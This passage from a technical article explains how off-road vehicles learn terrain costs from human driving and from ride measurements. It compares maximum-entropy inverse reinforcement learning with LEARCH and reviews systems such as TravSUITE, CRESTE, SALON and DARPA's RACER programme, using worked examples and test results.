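However, a network has far more parameters. Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation*, warn that tens or hundreds of thousands of parameters can produce confident but wrong costs for terrain that drivers rarely visited. They cite earlier work on urban driving in which rarely visited parts of the map received few corrections and had poor costs. LEARCH has the same weakness, but its simple regressors limit how implausible the costs can become.

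### Giving every path a probability

Most of these networks learn by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart, Bagnell and colleagues introduced in 2008. It assumes that drivers usually, but not always, take low-cost paths. The probability of a path *P* is

*p*(*P*) = exp(−*C*(*P*)) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the sum of exp(−*C*) over all paths between the same two points. A path that costs 1 more than another is therefore less likely by a factor of about 2.7. Training looks for the costs that make the demonstrated path *E* as probable as possible, which means minimising

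−ln *p*(*E*) = *C*(*E*) − (−ln *Z*).

−ln *Z* is a soft minimum of the path costs. If one path costs much less than all the others, −ln *Z* nearly equals that path's cost. The objective therefore has nearly the same form as that of maximum margin planning, which is the cost of the demonstration minus the lowest path cost on a map with the loss subtracted.

The updates are alike too. Maximum-entropy training raises the cost of a cell in proportion to

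(expected visits) − (visits by the demonstration),

where the expected visits are an average over all paths, weighted by their probabilities. LEARCH uses the visits of the single best path instead.

The earlier example, in which the driver takes 8 cells of grass over 4 cells of bushes, shows how much this matters. The table leaves out LEARCH's loss and gives each method's update as the cost of the detour falls relative to the direct route.

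| Cost of detour minus cost of direct route | Probability of direct route | Maximum-entropy update (bushes, grass) | LEARCH update (bushes, grass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | +3.93, −7.86 | +4, −8 |
| 1 | 73% | +2.92, −5.85 | +4, −8 |
| −1 | 27% | +1.08, −2.15 | 0, 0 |
| −4 | 2% | +0.07, −0.14 | 0, 0 |

LEARCH makes full corrections until the detour has the lower cost, then stops. The maximum-entropy corrections shrink gradually and keep widening the cost gap after that point.

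The probabilities also let the method handle drivers who disagree. If ten drivers face this choice and seven take the detour, training settles where the direct route's cost is 0.85 higher than the detour's, because exp(0.85) is about 7/3. LEARCH can only treat the other three drives as errors and absorb them as slack. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, similarly says that maximum-margin methods work very well when one reward function is clearly better than the alternatives, but that a probabilistic treatment suits some other cases better.

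Demonstrated paths that are too long also distort the learned costs less in maximum-entropy training than in ordinary LEARCH. Suppose a field of grass offers one path of 10 cells, ten paths of 12 and fifty of 14, and the driver takes one of 12. Ordinary LEARCH keeps lowering the cost of grass because the planner's path is always shorter than the driver's. Maximum-entropy training stops when the average path length under its model is 12 cells, which happens when grass costs 0.98 per cell. The model treats the extra distance as random variation in the driver's choice rather than a preference for grass.

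Training takes a lot of computation. A program can't list every path, so it works backwards from the goal to find the probability of each move from each cell, then forwards from the start to add up the expected visits to each cell. It has to repeat both passes every time the network changes.

### Opposite costs for the same pits

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Off-road Autonomous Vehicles Traversability Analysis and Trajectory Planning*, used this method to test whether different driving would teach different costs for pits and other holes. Their network received a map 25 metres square that recorded only the height of the highest laser return in each cell. They trained four versions on 320 scenes each. One learned from ordinary driving on straight, flat roads. The other three learned from roads with pits. The example paths avoided the pits for one version, crossed them only if they blocked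 the way for another, and crossed all of them for the third.

All four versions assigned a high cost to trees and bushes, but their costs for pits differed. The version trained on examples of avoiding pits gave them a higher cost than flat road, while the two trained on examples of crossing pits gave them a lower one. The version trained only on flat roads planned routes straight over pits, the same failure as driving into a pond that no example had covered.

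In one of these results, the network learned to assign pits a lower cost than flat road. The examples don't justify this, because a driver who crosses pits only when they block the way hasn't shown a preference for them. The examples probably contained many crossings and few cases where the driver could easily have crossed a pit but didn't.

The study also provides limited evidence about people, because nobody drove into the pits. The group imagined a more capable vehicle and generated the paths across them by computer, and the learned costs never controlled a vehicle. Like the earlier satellite maps for following roads and hiding in trees, the experiment shows that a method can learn opposite preferences from the same terrain data.

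Zhu and colleagues also made the planner inside the training loop track which of eight directions the vehicle was facing and choose between driving forwards and reversing. Depending on the experiment, the planned paths were 9% to 76% closer to the demonstrations than those from an earlier network that ignored heading. Computing time rose from 0.4 to 0.9 seconds per example.

### Turning uncertainty into a tolerance for risk

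Triest and colleagues made training faster and more faithful to how the vehicle moves. They replaced the backward and forward passes with model predictive path integral control (MPPI), a planner that simulates about 2,000 sequences of steering and speed commands and gives more weight to those with lower costs. They computed the expected visits from the weighted simulations. Because the simulations use a model of the vehicle's motion, they leave out turns the vehicle could not make, which reduces the mismatch that caused problems for Crusher's local planner. Training took 0.3 seconds per example.

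The vehicle was a Yamaha Viking, an all-terrain vehicle that Carnegie Mellon had converted to drive itself. The group recorded about an hour of driving for training and 15 minutes for testing, over terrain that included tall grass, bushes and steep gravel slopes. The network's input was still 12 hand-designed features, such as height, slope and roughness, computed from laser scans.

The program cut the drives into 7.5-second pieces and treated the end of each piece as the goal. This helps when a driver went left around a tree but could just as well have gone right, since the end of the piece often determines which side to take. But if a driver spends a minute going around a wood, each short piece ends at another point on the detour, so the network can fit each piece without accounting for why the driver avoided the trees.

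To measure uncertainty, the group trained 16 networks from different random starting weights. The networks produce similar costs for common terrain, but their costs may differ for terrain that the examples hardly cover. The program combines the 16 costs for each cell into one using conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the outcomes worse than some threshold.

For example, all 16 networks might give dirt a cost of 1, while 12 of them give tall grass a cost of 2 and the other four give it 10. The average for tall grass is 4. A cautious operator could use the average of the highest quarter, which is 10, and a bold one the average of the lowest quarter, which is 2. To avoid the grass, the vehicle would accept a detour on dirt of up to 10 times the grass's width under the cautious setting, but only twice its width under the bold one. Changing the setting requires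 no retraining. The cost of dirt is 1 under either setting because the networks agree about it.

The published scale runs from −1 (boldest) to 1 (most cautious), and 0 gives the plain average. At 0.9, the result depends on the highest tenth of the estimates, which is only one or two of the 16 networks' estimates.

On the test drives, the best networks brought planned paths 44% closer to the driver's than a simple rule that assigned high costs to tall objects. An ensemble of linear cost functions did almost as well, with an average error of 1.85, against 1.79 for the best networks and 3.22 for the simple rule. Another version of the network did worse than the linear functions, at 1.97. With 12 well-chosen features, a network could improve only slightly on linear functions, much as small trees had added little to LEARCH's linear steps on Crusher. The two differed more clearly in their response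 to the risk setting, which hardly changed the linear cost maps but visibly changed the costs of slopes and grass in the networks' maps.

The group then drove a 1.6-kilometre course near Pittsburgh with each cost map, keeping the rest of the software the same. A safety driver took over if the vehicle was about to hit something or missed a waypoint by more than four metres.

| Cost map | Distance driven autonomously (m) | Average speed (m/s) | Interventions |
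|---|---|---|---|
| Height-based rule | 1,465 | 3.21 | 7 |
| Learned, bold (−0.9) | 1,482 | 3.25 | 4 |
| Learned, neutral (0) | 1,498 | 3.29 | 3 |
| Learned, cautious (0.9) | 1,592 | 3.14 | 4 |

The 57% reduction in interventions was a drop from 7 to 3. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time. The qualitative differences are more convincing. With the learned maps, the vehicle cut a corner over grass about 15 centimetres high instead of taking the long way around, as it did with the height-based rule. It avoided grass of about 25 centimetres on the cautious setting and drove through taller patches on the bold setting.

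The height-based rule was much easier to beat than Crusher's engineered costs, which people had tuned for more than three years. The trial shows that learned costs handle vegetation better than a rule that mistakes it for an obstacle, but not that they would beat carefully tuned costs. Somebody also has to choose the risk setting, and Triest and colleagues call the right choice an open problem.

### Systems of 2025 and 2026

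More recent systems often take their features from a vision foundation model, a large network already trained on an enormous collection of images. It outputs hundreds of numbers for each part of a camera image, and things that look alike tend to have similar numbers. A robot can use these numbers where Crusher used designed features, so a pond and a patch of bare dirt may already have different numbers before anyone collects a demonstration. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2024) combined human driving data with object outlines from such a model to predict where a vehicle can go.

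*TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) returns to a method close to LEARCH. It uses the maximum-entropy objective, but each update compares the driver's visits with those of one good path under the current costs rather than an average over all paths. The map covers 100 metres by 100 metres and combines laser measurements with features from a vision foundation model. Training uses 50-metre segments of driving. The segments have a fixed length rather than a fixed duration because drivers slow down on difficult ground, so fixed-duration segments would contain shorter, simpler paths where the terrain is most interesting.

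The same network learns to predict ground that the robot can't see yet. For each moment of a recorded drive, the program builds a second map that includes what the sensors picked up later, and trains the network to predict that map from the earlier data. Crusher's onboard system had to take the cost of unseen ground from a prior map or a constant. This network can predict that a track continues behind a ridge, and the vehicle can drive more cautiously where the prediction is uncertain.

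On a real vehicle, filling in hidden ground and adjusting for risk together led to 80% fewer navigation errors and 5% higher speeds. These figures measure the effect of those two additions, so they provide little evidence about whether learned costs beat hand-tuned ones.

Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues (2025), in *CRESTE*, use a different kind of human input. Their robot, a small wheeled Clearpath Jackal, drove mainly in cities, along pavements and through parks, although the test places included trails. The training has three stages:

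1. Learn costs from three hours of ordinary demonstrations, using features from vision foundation models.
2. Find scenes where the planned path differs from the driver's, generate several alternative paths by shifting points on the driver's path at random, and ask a person to mark the bad ones.
3. Train again, lowering costs on the driver's path and raising them on both the planner's path and the paths marked as bad.

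The group calls the marked paths counterfactuals. These paths address a weakness of LEARCH, which raises the cost of ground only if the current best path crosses it. A person can mark a path through a pond as bad without anyone driving near the water, even if no planner would have taken that path. Marking paths is also quick because it uses existing recordings.

Across five short test routes, the robot needed an average of 1.8 interventions per 100 metres with the marked paths in the training set and 7.4 without them. A rule based only on the shape of the surroundings needed 10.8. On a longer urban route, the full system drove 1.9 kilometres with one intervention. The strongest alternative, which added a learned terrain cost to a geometric one, needed 48 interventions in 1.3 kilometres before it ran out of time. The group ran each short route only twice, but these differences are much larger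 than those on the Pittsburgh course.

For prior maps, *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* provides the most direct recent comparison with hand-designed costs. The researchers collected 1,130 kilometres of GPS traces from 299 areas, nearly 400 times the distance in Crusher's onboard training set. They kept 20 of the areas out of training and used 356 human routes from them for the test. For each route, a planner proposed four paths on each cost map, and the score was the gap between the human route and the closest of the four. This gap is in effect the length of the shortest leash that could join two people walking the two paths.

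| Prior map | Average gap to the human route (m) |
|---|---|
| Height alone | 108.4 |
| Trailblazer (learned from driving) | 91.6 |
| Hand-designed formula, tuned for each site | 68.4 |
| Learned from GPS traces and laser data | 61.3 |

The learned map came 10% closer than the hand-designed one overall and was closer on 62.5% of the individual routes. It used the same settings everywhere, whereas the hand-designed formula needed different weights at each site. Those weights came from an exhaustive computer search, so the formula was probably a stronger baseline than one an engineer had tuned by trial and error. Learning from drivers does not guarantee a better map, since Trailblazer, which was also learned from driving, did considerably worse than the formula.

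None of these scores comes from a moving vehicle. In the field trials, the robot used either the learned map or no long-range map, so the hand-designed map was never tested there. *CRESTE* did test its robot against hand-designed geometric costs on real ground, but those costs could not distinguish grass from pavement. Neither experiment compared learned costs in the field with costs that engineers had spent years tuning, as the Crusher trials did.

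### RACER

DARPA returned to fast off-road driving in 2021 with its Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency (RACER) programme. As with Crusher, the agency supplied the vehicles and research teams supplied the software. DARPA's *Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency* page describes cycles of development and testing, with an emphasis on speed and resilience. The tests took place about every six months. DARPA (2024) lists three at military sites in California between March 2022 and March 2023 and a fourth in autumn 2023, after which two teams continued into the second phase.

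DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) reports an eighth and final experiment at Fort Irwin and two trials with soldiers. In October 2025, Army engineers used a large RACER vehicle to carry a rocket-launched charge that clears a path through minefields. In November, a cavalry regiment sent smaller vehicles on long-range reconnaissance during a live exercise. The programme manager, Stuart Young, says retraining a model for new terrain now takes a day instead of the usual weeks.

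If that holds generally, it strengthens the argument that learned costs are quick to update. But DARPA's account gives no intervention rates and doesn't compare learned costs with hand-tuned ones. DARPA also attributes the faster adaptation to the whole perception system, and the cost map is only one part of that system.

Published research connected with RACER shows only some of the programme's methods. Viswanath and colleagues tested Trailblazer at sites in North Carolina in association with RACER. Trailblazer trains a network through a version of the A* search algorithm that passes errors in the planned path back to the cost map. The first 4,000 training examples came from a simulator, and later ones were GPS traces of real vehicles. One of the network's inputs was a set of five terrain classes that the group had ranked by risk, from traversable ground to water, so the network did not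 learn all its features from driving. Two of the people behind *TravSUITE* work at Field AI, a company that grew out of DARPA-funded research at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

### Costs from the vehicle's own ride

The main alternative to copying drivers is to have the vehicle measure the terrain as it drives. Its accelerometers record how much it shakes, or wheel measurements show how far its actual speed falls short of the commanded speed. The software pairs each measurement with the appearance of the ground at that spot, then predicts the same measurement for similar ground ahead. Crusher's far-range system also learned from a second, closer look at the ground, but its training values came from another cost function instead of measurements of the ride.

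*SALON* (Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind on the Yamaha Viking. Each stored sample contains the visual features of the ground under a tyre, the vehicle's speed, and the roughness of the ride. The system uses these samples to predict the average roughness of every cell ahead and how uncertain that prediction is. An operator can set a tolerance for risk, as with the 16 networks. When the memory is full, the system discards a sample of the most common terrain and speed instead of the oldest one, so a long drive on grass doesn't erase the few samples from a short stretch of gravel.

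This approach doesn't need an expert, and the vehicle keeps learning after it leaves the training site. Sivaprakasam and colleagues report that after seconds of experience, their vehicle navigated kilometre-long courses about as well as methods trained on 100 to 1,000 times as much data. Their cost maps could also distinguish rough gravel in the middle of a trail. A driver might steer straight over the gravel, and the demonstration would then not show that it was rougher.

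Their comparisons included costs that people had set by hand for each terrain class and Velociraptor, a system that had learned from human driving. After less than a minute of experience, their method produced maps that looked better than the hand-set ones and had nearly as much detail as Velociraptor's. This judgement is based on pictures of the maps, but the vehicle also drove with each method, so the tests did compare a hand-tuned cost map with learned ones on a real off-road vehicle.

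Ride measurements can also capture how cost varies with speed, direction and vehicle, which a single terrain cost can't. *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* (2026) summarises METAVerse, which predicts vertical acceleration from the shape of the ground and the vehicle's speed, and keeps updating its network from recent driving. *DGT-Map* (2026) defines cost as the disturbance to a particular vehicle travelling in a particular direction. A rutted track could then have a low cost along the ruts and a high cost across them, and the same log could have different costs for a small robot and a large truck.

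### Whether one measurement can rank trade-offs

Silver and colleagues objected to using a single physical quantity as the cost, because an operator cares about several things and has to trade them off. For example, suppose a trail has a roughness of 0.02 and the grass beside it has a roughness of 0.01. If roughness is the cost, the vehicle will drive up to twice as far to stay on the grass, although no passenger could feel the difference.

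Adding a fixed cost per metre of distance corrects this. With an extra 0.5 per metre, the trail costs 0.52 and the grass 0.51, so the vehicle will hardly detour. But the 0.5 can't come from accelerometer data. A person has to decide how much shaking to accept to save a metre of driving, and Crusher's engineers found that decision hard to make by hand.

Existing systems make this decision in the planner, where a weight balances terrain cost against progress towards the goal. *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* describes its planner's cost as a trade-off of this kind. Systems that learn from drivers also use such a weight. Zhang and colleagues set the goal's weight to a tenth of the learned cost's and list the need for manual tuning as a limitation.

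The vehicle also can't take ride measurements of things it must never touch, such as trees. Sivaprakasam and colleagues therefore have a person click once on a tree in an image, and the system permanently stores the tree's features with a high roughness value. The system also treats ground as impassable if it looks unlike anything in its reference images, which is safe but will sometimes block a harmless route.

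Their system also uses human judgement to weight the parts of its roughness measure, which combines several accelerations with the movement of the suspension. The group had a passenger score the terrain from 0 to 1 during a short drive, then fitted the weights to those scores. This answers part of the objection well, because scoring a ride is easier than writing a formula for it. But the passenger rated only how bad the ground was, so the scores don't measure how long a detour would be worth taking to avoid it.

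The forest and grassland system of Mattamala and colleagues combines the two sources differently. A person first drives the robot over suitable ground to show where it may go. The gap between the robot's commanded and actual speed shows how well it moves there. The system heavily penalises ground unlike any it has driven on, so someone has to drive it over every kind of terrain it will need to cross. It, too, does not specify how far the robot should detour.

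*Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* has the best measured test of combining physical evidence with human choices, although its physical evidence is the shape and reflectivity of the ground, not the ride. For 73 pairs of endpoints, the test compared a route many vehicles had taken with one few had taken. A useful map should rate the popular route as easier. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference in ratings was only 0.019 for a network trained on the driven routes alone. It rose to 0.124 when targets for slope, sudden height changes and laser reflectivity were added, and to 0.200 when mapped roads and driven tracks were also given high targets.

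So this network learned very little about terrain from recorded driving alone, probably in part because its training, unlike LEARCH's, ignores the shorter routes that the driver rejected. But the remedy also depended on human choices. The group chose the slope target, which falls to half its maximum at about 30 degrees, and kept the weights on all the physical targets low so that the driven routes would take precedence in any conflict.

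The Crusher group's objection therefore still holds, but in a narrower form. A ride measurement can rank ground within seconds by one property that matters, and over kilometre-long courses that was enough to compete with costs learned from a driver. A person still decides how much that property counts against distance, time or danger.

Some newer designs make that exchange rate easier to change. *Terrain Costmap Generation via Scaled Preference Conditioning* (2025) describes a system that lets users adjust the relative costs of terrains during a mission, without limiting the robot to a fixed list of terrain classes. With *SALON*, the operator can set the roughest acceptable ride, and the system estimates how fast the vehicle can cross each cell without exceeding it. A planner could use those speeds to compare routes by travel time. If the estimated speeds were 3 metres per second on a rough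 track and 6 on smooth grass, 100 metres of track would take 33 seconds and a 180-metre detour over grass would take 30, so the detour would be worthwhile. The operator would have to set only the roughness limit, but that limit would not account for the chance of hitting a stump hidden in the grass.
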